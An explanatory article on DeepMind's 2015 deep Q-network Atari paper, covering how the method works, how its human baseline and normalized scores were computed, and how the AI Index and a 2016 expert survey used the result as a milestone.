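# DeepMind's 2015 Atari paper and its comparison with a human player on 49 games

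## What DeepMind built and what the paper claimed

In February 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI company in London, published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* in the journal *Nature*. The paper described a computer program, called a deep Q-network (DQN), that learned to play 49 video games from the screen image and the score. The games came from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The researchers compared DQN's scores with those of a professional games tester and concluded that the two played at a comparable level. Later researchers kept using both the games and the comparison with human scores.

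DQN uses reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives an observation, chooses an action and then receives a number called the reward. Training changes the program so that its choices bring more reward over time, without anyone showing it the right move. In an Atari game, the observation is a screen image, the action is a joystick position with or without the button, and the reward is the change in score.

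### The games and the difficulty of learning from pixels

The Atari 2600 game console has 128 bytes of working memory, a screen of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and a one-button joystick that allows 18 different actions. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues turned it into a test for AI in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012; journal version 2013). Their software runs the original games on an emulator (a program that imitates the console), passes each screen image, or frame, to the learning program, and works out the reward from the score. The console shows 60 frames a second. An episode is one play, from the start until the game ends or a time limit runs out. Bellemare and colleagues wanted varied tasks designed by someone else, in this case commercial game designers, so that researchers could not build a test to suit their own method.

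The learning programs of the time worked from features, simple facts about the picture that researchers expected to be useful, rather than from the picture itself. Researchers wrote software to extract the features, and the program learned only how much weight to give each one. One of the feature sets in the 2012 paper subtracts the background, divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records which of the 128 colours appear in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no facts. With features like these, learning programs beat simple baselines such as random play on 40 of 55 games.

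Earlier failures explain this caution. In 1992 a program named TD-Gammon combined reinforcement learning with a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training. It learned to play backgammon about as well as the best humans. In *DQN and Atari Games*, a lecture at Duke University, Parr (2025) says that for the next 20 years many people tried to repeat this success in other domains, but they often got bad play or weights that grew without limit, and largely fell back on linear methods, which just add up weighted features.

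Neural networks had learned to recognise objects in photographs from huge collections that people had labelled by hand, but a game has no such labels. The points for a good move may arrive thousands of time steps later, consecutive frames are almost identical, and the scenes the program meets change as its play changes. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described these obstacles and reported a first version of DQN that coped with them on seven games.

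That workshop paper already had the main idea and most of the method. The program outscored all earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human on three: Pong, the racing game Enduro, and Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. It was far behind the human on the other four games. On Q*bert, for example, it averaged 1,952 points to the human's 18,900.

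The researchers had picked the earlier seven games themselves, so those results were weak support for a claim of generality. For the *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues used the 49 games that had published results for the earlier methods they wanted to beat. Most of these games had originally been selected at random. Bellemare and colleagues used 55 games in the 2012 paper, five for development and 50 drawn at random from 123 eligible titles. DeepMind therefore had little room to choose games that suited DQN, which is one of the study's better features.

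### How the program works

DQN is built around a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. Before the network receives an image, the software combines two successive frames by keeping the higher value for each pixel, because the console drew some objects only in every other frame. It then removes the colour and shrinks the image to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network takes the four latest images as input, because a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving.

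Three convolutional layers come next. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and each filter detects one local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. DQN has 32 filters of 8 by 8 points in the first layer, 64 of 4 by 4 in the second and 64 of 3 by 3 in the third. A hidden layer of 512 units combines their results, and the output layer produces one number for each of the 4 to 18 actions available, depending on the game. The network has about 1.5 million weights, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016).

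The program normally takes the action with the highest number and repeats it for four frames, so it makes 15 decisions per second of play. It chooses some actions at random so that it also tries actions with lower numbers. All of its actions are random at the start of training, but the random share soon falls to one in ten.

Each output number estimates an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.99 per decision, so a point 100 decisions ahead, or just under seven seconds, counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

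Nobody has the true values, so the program checks each estimate against the reward it actually received plus its own estimate for the next moment. This is Q-learning, a method from 1989. The figure that the estimate should move towards is the target:

target = reward + 0.99 × (highest estimated value in the next situation)

If the episode ends, the target is the reward alone. The error measure that training reduces, the loss, is the square of the difference:

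loss = (target − current estimate)²

Suppose in Breakout the network gives "left" a value of 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. In the new situation, the estimates for the four actions are 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98, the error is 0.98 and the loss is about 0.96. Training shifts all the weights slightly to reduce this loss, so the next time a similar picture appears, the value for "left" will be a little above 2.0. Over millions of such corrections, the values of earlier moves gradually come to reflect the points those moves led to.

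### Why it did not fall apart

Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) explain in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that Q-learning reaches the correct values under known conditions when it uses a lookup table with a separate entry for every situation and action. Atari has far too many possible screens for a table. A network can handle them, but only because situations share weights, so a correction for one screen changes the estimates for others. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the instability to this sharing.

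The problem can arise with just two screens and one weight. Let the estimate for screen A be *w* and the estimate for screen B, which always follows A, be 2*w*. Neither brings any points, so both values should be zero. If *w* is 1, the target for A is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and training raises *w* to close the gap. But that raises the estimate for B twice as fast, so the gap grows with each correction. The estimates diverge, although every step was sensible. Training on B as well fixes the problem in this case. If the game ends at B, its target is zero, and training on B lowers *w* more than training on A raises it.

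DQN combines three features that researchers call the "deadly triad" because together they can make training unstable. Its estimates share weights, its targets rest on its own estimates, and it trains on experience from a different way of playing than the one it is learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) studies when this combination does harm. DQN's designers added two devices to keep it stable.

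Experience replay is the older of these; Long-Ji Lin had described it in the early 1990s. At each decision the program records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and it keeps the latest million records. After every four decisions it draws 32 records at random and trains on those. A program that trained only on its latest moves would get long runs of nearly identical pictures. If it rated left as the best move, it would train almost entirely on scenes from the left-hand side, and a small change in its ratings could then shift all its training data to the right-hand side. A random draw mixes old and new play, so screen B turns up along with screen A.

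The other device is a separate target network, a copy of the main network that the program uses only to calculate targets. The program overwrites the copy with the current weights every 10,000 steps and keeps it fixed in between, so the estimates move towards a target that doesn't change. In the two-screen case this would only slow the runaway growth, since *w* would stop at 1.98 until the copy was next overwritten and then climb again. Neither device is guaranteed to work, and the evidence for them is experimental.

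Mnih and colleagues tested them by switching each one on and off, in training runs a fifth as long as the main ones. For each combination they reported the highest average score that the program reached in periodic tests. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, of a Stanford course, gives the results for five games:

| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
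| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 141 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,102 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 275 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

In Breakout, replay accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without it the program scores very few points, with or without a target network. Seaquest is the exception, because there the target network alone raises the score more than replay alone, and the two together raise it far more than either. The deep network mattered too, because the Breakout score was again 3 when the researchers kept replay and the target network but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer.

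These results show that DQN needed the two devices, but not that neural Q-learning in general does. The much simpler algorithm in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) uses neither. It keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range and plays many copies of a game in parallel, and its Atari scores are competitive with those of far more elaborate successors to DQN.

DQN's own training was also unstable. Roderick and colleagues rebuilt the program and found that it could average over 400 in Breakout and then, after more training, only about 200. DeepMind dealt with this by saving the network that did best in tests during training, so a published score comes from the best point in a training run rather than its end. Van Hasselt and colleagues later identified overestimation as one cause. The training target always uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which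 is more likely than the others to be too high. They observed inflated values in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell when the inflation began.

The main scores hold up reasonably well. Roderick and colleagues tested their own version on three games, and it averaged 19.7 in Pong compared with DeepMind's 18.9, 339 in Breakout compared with 401, and 6,309 in Seaquest compared with 5,286.

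### What was the same for every game

DeepMind based its claim of generality on using the same network design, learning method and numerical settings for all 49 games, including the number of frames for which each action repeats. The 2013 version had needed a different number for one game, Space Invaders, because its lasers blinked in step with the frames that the program skipped.

DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, so nothing learned in Pong carried over to Breakout. Training on each game took about a week on one graphics processor and covered about 38 days' worth of play. The paper's phrase "a single algorithm" refers to one training method, which produced 49 networks that each specialized in one game.

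The researchers chose the system's settings through what they call an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), all of which are among the 49 in the reported results. The settings were fixed in advance for the other 44.

Mnih and colleagues also limited every reward during training to between −1 and 1, because point values vary enormously between games. This let them use the same settings for all the games, but any gain of a point or more counted as 1, however large it was. They acknowledge that this could affect performance. The final results are in ordinary game points. Clipping the rewards probably lowered DQN's scores in some games, so it does not inflate the comparison with the tester.

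In games where the player has several lives, the emulator supplied the number left, and during training the software treated each lost life as the end of the episode. Since no reward can follow the end of an episode, this in effect trained the program to treat losing a life as the worst possible outcome. Roderick and colleagues trained with and without this rule. In Breakout it made early learning much faster, though the version without it had caught up on average by about halfway through training. In Seaquest it gave significantly better scores throughout, and they judged it essential to matching DeepMind's results. The methods section of DeepMind's paper lists the life count among the program's prior knowledge, but the abstract describes a program "receiving only the pixels and the game score as inputs", which is not quite right. The help was modest, since a human player sees the lives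 on the screen and understands at once what losing one means.

### The claims, and two games

Mnih and colleagues report that DQN outperformed the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It also achieved more than 75% of the professional tester's score on 29 of them, on a scale where random play counts as zero. They chose the 75% mark themselves as the threshold for a human level of play. From these results, they conclude that DQN reached "a level comparable to that of a professional human games tester" across the 49 games.

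The claim about earlier methods is more solid than the claim about the human tester. It rests on a comparison between programs on games that DeepMind did not select, and the earlier methods had the advantage of hand-made features. The claim about the tester depends on how one person played and on DeepMind's choice of threshold, three quarters of the human score, which DQN failed to reach on 20 of the 49 games.

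Breakout was the showcase game. DQN averaged 401 points and the tester 32, but the program's method drew the attention. It learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball up behind it, where the ball bounces around and destroys bricks without the player having to do anything. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's announcement for a general audience, call such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". The network's estimates partly support this description, because in one sequence reproduced in the *Nature* paper they rose before the program scored the points. The predicted value was about 17 while the program cleared the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through, and over 23 once it was behind the wall.

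The tunnel is hard to learn because aiming at the side brings no extra reward at first. Roderick and colleagues point out that the ball breaks a brick after every bounce whichever way the player aims it, so the advantage appears only later, as a small difference between nearly equal estimates. But Breakout gives a reward for every brick on the way to the tunnel, and a program that plays at random will hit a few from its first games.

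Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, ladders and traps, gives a beginner almost no reward. DQN scored 0 in it, the same as random play, while the human tester averaged 4,367. DeepMind names it as an example of the games that remain a major challenge because they demand longer-term planning, and Bellemare and colleagues had singled it out for the same reason in 2012. A simpler problem arises before any planning. A commenter on *Deep Q Networks Explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the player must get past several obstacles in the right way before the first reward, which random actions will practically never do. DQN had no other means of exploring. As long as the reward is always zero, the target in the update rule contains only the network's own earlier guesses, so more training of the same kind gives it nothing to learn from.

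## How the human was measured and the score calculated

For each of the 49 games, the tester practiced for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes. Mnih and colleagues averaged the scores from those episodes, which gave 4,367 points in Montezuma's Revenge. They then converted DQN's score to a percentage, with 0% set at the score of a program that pressed buttons at random and 100% at the tester's score.

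### The test conditions

The tester played on the same emulator as DQN, at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. The researchers switched off the sound because DQN received none. They also did not let the tester pause, save or reload a game, since a player who can reload a saved game after a failure can build up a score that no single attempt would produce. Each episode lasted five minutes at most, even if the tester still had lives left.

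DQN played each game 30 times with the same five-minute limit. The emulator has no randomness, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game, and a program could score well by repeating one memorized sequence. To guard against this, Mnih and colleagues had DQN do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each episode, so it took over in a slightly different situation each time. DQN also chose a random action 5% of the time, or about once every 1.3 seconds at 15 decisions a second.

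Those random actions probably lowered DQN's scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues later tuned Double DQN, their version of the program that corrects for overestimated values. One change was to use fewer random actions, only 0.1% of the total during testing. They report that every change improved the results.

The random player chose a new action ten times a second and repeated it in between. That is about as fast as a person can press the fire button, and a random player that fired faster could have earned misleadingly high scores in a few games. The researchers also tried a random player that acted 60 times a second. It changed DQN's final percentage by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN was far ahead of the tester in all six, so the choice of speed hardly affects the comparison.

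The paper gives much less detail about the human. Mnih and colleagues call the tester a professional but do not say who it was, whether they already knew the games, what kind of controller they used, or whether they were still improving after two hours. One caption mentions "human players", although the text describes a single tester. The paper reports the spread of DQN's scores over its 30 episodes, but only an average for the tester. In Time Pilot, DQN averaged 5,947 points and the tester 5,925, and a reader cannot tell whether the difference could be due to chance.

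### From points to percentages

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so the researchers converted each of DQN's averages into what later papers call a human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = 100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. A program can score above 100% or below zero.

Subtracting the random score matters because a plain ratio of the program's score to the human's would often mislead. In Pong, the score is the points won minus the points lost. The random player averaged −20.7, the tester 9.3 and DQN 18.9. DQN's raw score is about twice the tester's, but DQN beat the random score by 39.6 points and the tester beat it by 30, so DQN's result is 132% of the tester's. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, all three averages are negative, so a plain ratio would make no sense.

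Van Hasselt and colleagues reprint the raw averages from the 2015 paper. Four games show how widely the results vary:

| Game | Random | Tester | DQN | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 399.5 / 30.1 | 1,327% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,181.8 | 5,286.0 | 5,217.6 / 20,113.4 | 26% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,366.7 | 0 | 0 / 4,366.7 | 0% |
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 26,427.2 / 1,040.7 | 2,539% |

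Video Pinball is DQN's best result of all 49, at more than 25 times the human level, but its raw score is only about two and a half times the tester's. The percentage is so high because the tester barely beat random play, which earned 94% as many points. The scale from 0% (random play) to 100% (the tester) therefore covers only 1,041 points, which would be about five percentage points in Seaquest. If the tester had scored 6% more, that range would have doubled and the same DQN score would have come to about 1,270%.

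### The 75% mark

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), another DeepMind paper, lists DQN's percentage for every game. DQN reached at least 75% on 29 games, which matches the reported count of games at human level. It reached at least 100%, meaning that it equalled or beat the tester, on 23. The six games in between are Enduro (97%), Fishing Derby (94%), Up and Down (93%), Ice Hockey (79%), Q*bert (78%) and H.E.R.O. (77%).

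The article gives no reason for choosing 75%. A threshold of 70% would also have given 29 games, and one of 80% would have given 26, so the choice does not look like an attempt to include more games. But the threshold does affect whether DQN reached human level on most of the 49 games, since it did so on 29 at 75% but would have done so on only 23, slightly less than half, at 100%.

The word "comparable" is a bigger problem than the threshold. DQN was within 25 percentage points of the tester in only 12 of the 49 games. It scored more than twice the human mark in 14 games and less than half in another 12. One of the two was clearly better in most games, and the overall similarity comes from adding up large wins and large losses.

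### Mean and median

DQN's results on the 49 games range from 0% to 2,539%. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculate a mean of 241.1% and a median of 93.5% for them. The mean makes DQN seem well over twice as good as the tester, but its median result is slightly below the tester's level.

The mean is high because of a few games. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout together contribute 47% of the sum of all 49 scores, and without them the mean of the other 46 games is about 136%. Dropping Video Pinball alone lowers the mean from 241% to 193% but the median only from 93.5% to 93.1%. The median is the score of the middle-ranked game, Fishing Derby, so it does not depend on how far ahead the top games are.

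In all three games, the gap between the random score and the tester's score is small. In Breakout, every 30 extra points add 100 percentage points. In Private Eye, a detective game in which the tester scored 69,571, the same gain takes about 69,500 points. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduced a successor to DQN, used a different measure for its game-by-game comparisons because a tiny improvement over an earlier program could otherwise appear as a gain of hundreds of percent. That measure divides the improvement by the gap between the random score and either the human's score or the earlier program's, whichever is higher.

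The median is the better summary of DQN's typical result, but it doesn't show how badly DQN did in its worst games. DQN could have scored 90% in Montezuma's Revenge instead of 0%, and the median would still have been 93.5%. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) describes the median as the most common summary score for Atari. It also reports that normalized scores still differed between games by many orders of magnitude, and uses their logarithms to keep the highest-scoring games from dominating the analysis.

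More recent papers often use the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls it the standard metric. For DQN's 49 game scores, it is about 102%. The same results can place DQN just below the tester, just above, or far ahead, depending on the kind of average.

### Starting from human positions

The few idle steps at the start of DQN's episodes delayed its first move by at most two seconds, so the program still began from nearly the same position each time. Nair and colleagues introduced a harder test, called human starts. For each game, they took 100 positions from a human professional's play and had the program continue from each one. The episode ended when the game did or after 30 minutes, including the time the human had played. Only points earned by the program counted. The random player started from the same positions.

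DQN's median score fell from 93.5% to 47.5% and its mean from 241.1% to 122.0%, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. By the per-game figures of Nair and colleagues, DQN reached 75% in 19 games instead of 29. In Zaxxon, a shooting game, its average dropped from 4,977 points to 831, or from 54% to about 4%. In seven games, including Asterix and Wizard of Wor, it did worse than random play. Its performance in Breakout hardly declined, with an average of 304 points and a score of 1,149%.

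A likely explanation is that DQN trained only on situations that its own play led to, and a human's play leads to others. But the time limit changed along with the starting positions, rising from five minutes to 30, and the test had its own set of human scores, with 6,371 points in Alien compared with the original tester's 6,875. Those last two differences may explain some of the fall.

Double DQN's median score fell much less under the same change of test, from 114.7% under the original conditions to 88.4% from human starts. It used the same learning settings as DQN in both cases. The harder test therefore does not automatically halve a program's score, and DQN seems to have been unusually dependent on familiar positions.

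In Video Pinball, random play from the human starting positions averaged 20,452 points and the human only 15,641, so the formula's denominator was negative. A program that beat both would have received a negative percentage, and playing better would have lowered its score further. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) drops the denominator's minus sign, which makes such a program's score positive, but 100% in this game no longer means playing as well as the human. The paper keeps Video Pinball in the average, despite the game's large effect on the mean, so that its results remain comparable with earlier ones.

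### Two tables of human scores

Two different tables of human scores are attributed to the 2015 paper, apart from the scores for human starts. The tester has 6,875.4 points in Alien in one table and 7,127.7 in the other. The random scores are the same in both, but the human scores differ in 33 of the 49 games, ignoring a difference of a tenth of a point in Kung-Fu Master.

The table with 6,875.4 is the original. Van Hasselt and colleagues state that they use the same random and human scores as the 2015 paper, and their table gives DeepMind's published results, including the 29 games at 75% or above. With the other table, the same DQN scores reach 75% in only 26 games.

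The second table goes back at least to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in November 2015, nine months after the *Nature* paper. The table covers the 49 games from DeepMind's study and eight more. This set of 57 later became the standard test, under the name Atari-57. Neither the paper's description of the experiments nor its appendix explains where the new human scores came from.

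Longer play may partly explain why the human scores differ between the two tables. In Seaquest, the human score is 20,182 in the original table, 40,426 in the 30-minute test of Nair and colleagues, and 42,055 in the second table. Asteroids and Enduro follow the same pattern. Ms. Pac-Man does not: the human scored 15,693 in the original table and 15,375 in the 30-minute test, but only 6,952 in the second table. The two tables have identical scores in 15 games, so the second looks like a partial revision of the first, with no published explanation.

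The choice of table can change a result completely. In Boxing, the score is the number of punches landed minus the number received. DQN averaged 71.8 and random play 0.1. With the original tester's score of 4.3, DQN's result is 71.7 / 4.2, or about 1,708%. With the second table's 12.1, it is 71.7 / 12.0, or about 598%. A difference of fewer than eight punches in the human's average removes about 1,100 percentage points from DQN's score. Other games change in both directions:

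| Game | Tester, original table | Tester, second table | DQN, original table | DQN, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 4.3 | 12.1 | 1,708% | 598% |
| Assault | 1,496 | 742 | 246% | 604% |
| Beam Rider | 5,775 | 16,927 | 120% | 39% |
| Enduro | 310 | 861 | 97% | 35% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 6,952 | 13% | 30% |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 42,055 | 26% | 12% |

Across the 49 games, switching to the second table lowers DQN's mean from 241% to about 212% and its median from 93.5% to about 79%. By coincidence, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists a median of 79.1% for DQN. That figure covers 57 games and uses different raw scores for DQN, such as 1,620 in Alien instead of 3,069, so it is not a corrected version of the 93.5%.

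The confusion has lasted for more than a decade. In July 2026, Lu, Xia and colleagues printed the second table's values for 26 games in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* and credited them to the 2015 paper. They add that DeepMind distributes the same values with DQN Zoo, its collection of DQN-type programs, which probably helps explain why the wrong attribution persists. The error does little harm to their study, which tests programs that learn to simulate a game, because they count the games in which one program outscores another, and those counts depend only on raw scores. The human scores affect only how large the differences look.

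## How the result was used as a milestone of AI progress

### Reception in 2015

*Nature* published the DQN paper with a commentary, *Learning to see and act*, by Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Schölkopf accepted that DQN's performance was comparable to the human tester's. He admired how little the system differed from game to game, apart from its training data. The main methods had existed for decades, and he thought this made the engineering more creditable. He thought the success might be largely due to the deep network, which can represent a very complicated relation between screens and values if it has enough data. An emulator can supply huge amounts of data.

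Schölkopf also suggested that, for AI research, playing a video game may come closer to real-world problems than playing chess does. In the early days of AI, some people regarded a win over a professional chess player as the gold standard. By the time computers achieved this, researchers had learned that noisy input with many dimensions, such as a stream of images, was much harder for machines than chess, though animals deal with it all the time.

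He left several problems open. Nobody had a mathematical proof that this kind of learning works when the program collects its own data. DQN learned which pixels tend to go with points, but perhaps it also needed to learn causes, such as which pixels together make up an alien in Space Invaders. Without that, a program may pick up "superstitious" habits or fail when a character looks or behaves differently. DeepMind's percentages did not measure this last weakness, because the researchers tested each network on the game it had trained on, with the same graphics.

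Some news reports left out the 75% threshold. Popular Science's *Google's New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can* correctly reported that DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's level on 29 games. But Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, a news report for *Nature* itself, wrote that the program became good enough to beat a professional human player in more than half of the games. DQN matched or beat the tester in only 23 of the 49. The caption to the BBC's *AI program teaches itself to win computer games* is closer, describing DQN as "better than a professional human player" in half of the games.

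Both also called the games tester a "player", as Kumaran and Hassabis had done in DeepMind's own announcement. The wording matters because "professional player" suggests someone who makes a living by winning, while a tester is paid to check games.

Kumaran and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, hoped the method would lead to better Google products, such as an app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe on request, and would help scientists make sense of data in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. According to Jacobson (2015), in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, Hassabis told reporters that the next step was Nintendo games from the 1990s. After that, he wanted the program to master StarCraft and Civilization, two complex strategy games. He said a program that learned to drive in Grand Theft Auto might be useful in self-driving cars,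 and that his team was already adapting parts of the algorithm for Google's search and mobile apps.

Hassabis was cautious about the result. In The Guardian's *Google develops computer program capable of learning tasks independently*, he called it the "very first baby step" towards a general learning system, though an important one. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had warned the year before that something seriously dangerous could happen within five to ten years. Hassabis replied that the kind of technology people needed to worry about was decades away.

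DeepMind's researchers also volunteered DQN's main limitations. Volodymyr Mnih told reporters that it did badly in games that need planning, such as Ms. Pac-Man, and Hassabis said that it could not apply what it learned in one situation to another, which even toddlers can do. The researchers told The Guardian that DQN had no real memory and sometimes got stuck on one basic way of scoring a few points. These reports gave readers a fair account of the program's weaknesses but little information about how DeepMind had measured the human player's performance.

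### The AI Index

The AI Index is a Stanford University report, published in most years since 2017, that collects data on AI for policymakers, researchers, journalists and the public. The first edition, *The 2017 AI Index Report*, included DeepMind's Atari result in a list of areas where AI had come close to human performance or passed it, and discussed why such comparisons are difficult.

In *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) kept the Atari entry and added four new achievements. They credited DeepMind's system with human-level performance in a majority of the 49 games, gave Breakout as an example, and noted that some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, were still far out of reach. The human-level claim is correct if 75% of the tester's score counts as human level, but they did not mention that condition.

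In most of the other games on the list, the programs faced much stronger human opponents. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM's Watson beat two former winners of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In poker, a program called DeepStack played 11 professionals for more than 3,000 games each, enough for its advantage to be statistically significant. The Atari result is listed under the same heading, although its human comparison used one unnamed tester and about 20 episodes per game.

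According to a 2017 entry in the list, a program from Maluuba, a company that Microsoft had acquired, reached the maximum score of 999,900 in Ms. Pac-Man. That was about 64 times the tester's average in the game.

Shoham and colleagues warned against over-interpreting the list, writing that the tasks were highly specific and that the achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". This is right about the trained networks, since each of DeepMind's 49 networks could play only one game, but it is too strict about the training method. Bellemare and colleagues had drawn most of the games at random, so the results are decent evidence of how the same method would do on other Atari 2600 games, though not on other kinds of tasks.

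The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, repeated both the entry and the warning. It also recorded that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten a top professional at StarCraft II, one of the games Hassabis had mentioned in 2015. In the same chapter, a note on the human score for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, explained that the score came from a single person and so did not represent human performance in a large population. The Atari entry has no such note, although its human scores also came from a single person.

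The technical performance chapter of the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, has no section on games and does not include the list of milestones. It covers images, video, language, speech, reasoning and biology.

A chart in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* shows the best mean human-normalized score on Atari-57 each year. It ends in 2021 at about 9,620%, the score of GDI-H3, a program from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ByteDance. GDI-H3 nearly doubled the score of the previous record holder, DeepMind's MuZero, with a hundredth of the training data. It used 200 million frames, the same 38 days of play as DQN, while MuZero used 20 billion, or more than ten years of play.

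Stanford HAI concluded from these figures that GDI-H3 was "twice as effective" as MuZero. The mean does not support this, because a few games in which the human barely beat random play can dominate it, as they did for DQN. A program can therefore double the mean without improving in most games, or while still scoring below the human in some.

The chart also makes it hard to compare any program with a person, because its scale runs to 10,000% and the human mark of 100% is only one hundredth of the way up. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI charted the rating of the best chess programs alongside those of a novice, an intermediate player, an expert and Magnus Carlsen, who had the highest human rating on record. The chess chart shows when programs overtook each kind of player, but Atari research had no such range of human scores to use.

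Stanford HAI mistakenly described 100% on the Atari scale as "average human performance". The 100% mark is one professional tester's average score, and DeepMind did not measure how well people in general play. The mistake may come from reading "average" as describing the human population instead of the tester's episodes. An average person would probably score lower than a professional tester, at least with the same two hours of practice, but the 2015 data can't be used to estimate the difference. Because an average normally comes from a group, the label also hides that the figure depends on one person.

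The 2022 edition of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report* was the last to include Atari as a regular test. In the 2023 edition, the only reinforcement learning environment is Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Software generates new levels for these games, so a program can't rely on memorizing a fixed course. Stanford HAI explained in 2022 that Procgen was partly a response to critics who thought Atari and similar tests encouraged programs to become very good at one narrow skill.

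Procgen lasted only one more year in the index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* lists it among several tests that the editors had dropped because results were close to the maximum, no new best score had appeared, or researchers had moved on. The edition's section on reinforcement learning is about training language models with human feedback. The editors still compared AI with people, in a chart that shows each year's best result on nine tests, none of them a game, as a percentage of a human baseline. Unlike the Atari score, these percentages do not subtract the result of random guessing.

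The tests in later editions of Stanford HAI's AI Index reflect changes in what AI systems do. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* includes RE-Bench and GAIA among its tests for AI agents, and the *AI Index Report 2026* includes tests of software, mathematics, finance and law.

### Agent57 and the 2016 forecast

In 2016, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers who had published at leading conferences. The survey asked when 32 tasks would become feasible, and each person answered a random selection of the questions. One task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The question cited the *Nature* paper and used both its games and its standard of comparison, professional game testers. It also mentioned Frostbite as a game that requires planning and that DQN had played poorly.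 Grace (2020) gives the full wording in *Atari early*. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

In March 2020, DeepMind announced that a new program, Agent57, had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. These include Montezuma's Revenge, in which DQN had scored nothing and which the 2019 AI Index had still listed as out of reach. Beating the baseline in every game is a stricter criterion than a high mean, because a huge score in one game, such as Video Pinball, cannot make up for a loss in another. The 2022 AI Index does not mention Agent57 in its passage on Atari, because it charts record mean scores and Agent57 did not set one. MuZero held that record from late 2019 until GDI-H3 overtook it in 2021.

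Grace examined whether Agent57's result settled the forecast and thought it more likely than not that the task had become feasible. She believed the program used no knowledge of particular games, though she was unsure of the technical details. The survey's wording was "all Atari games", while Agent57 played 57 out of hundreds. Grace did not think this mattered much, because 50 of the 57 were chosen at random, so a method that mastered them would probably master most of the others with little extra work. But she acknowledged that researchers had spent eight years developing methods on these particular games, and that another set might have needed different methods.

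Grace was less certain about the human scores. For 49 of the games, the baseline appeared to come from the tester in DeepMind's 2015 paper, but she could not tell what Agent57 had been compared with in the other eight. The *Nature* paper did not cover those games. The second table of human scores does, but it has no published explanation. Grace also doubted that the testers were top players, since they had only two hours to practice and a quick online search turned up higher scores in a few games. The survey's respondents may have had stronger opponents in mind, in which case Agent57 did not quite achieve what they predicted.

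If Agent57 did accomplish the task, it took about four years, which was earlier than expected. The median respondent had given a 10% chance that the task would be feasible within five years, by 2021, and a 50% chance within ten years, by 2026. Grace was interested in this mainly as a check on the same researchers' forecasts about larger matters, such as when AI will do scientific research as well as people. She advised waiting for results on more of the 32 tasks before drawing conclusions.

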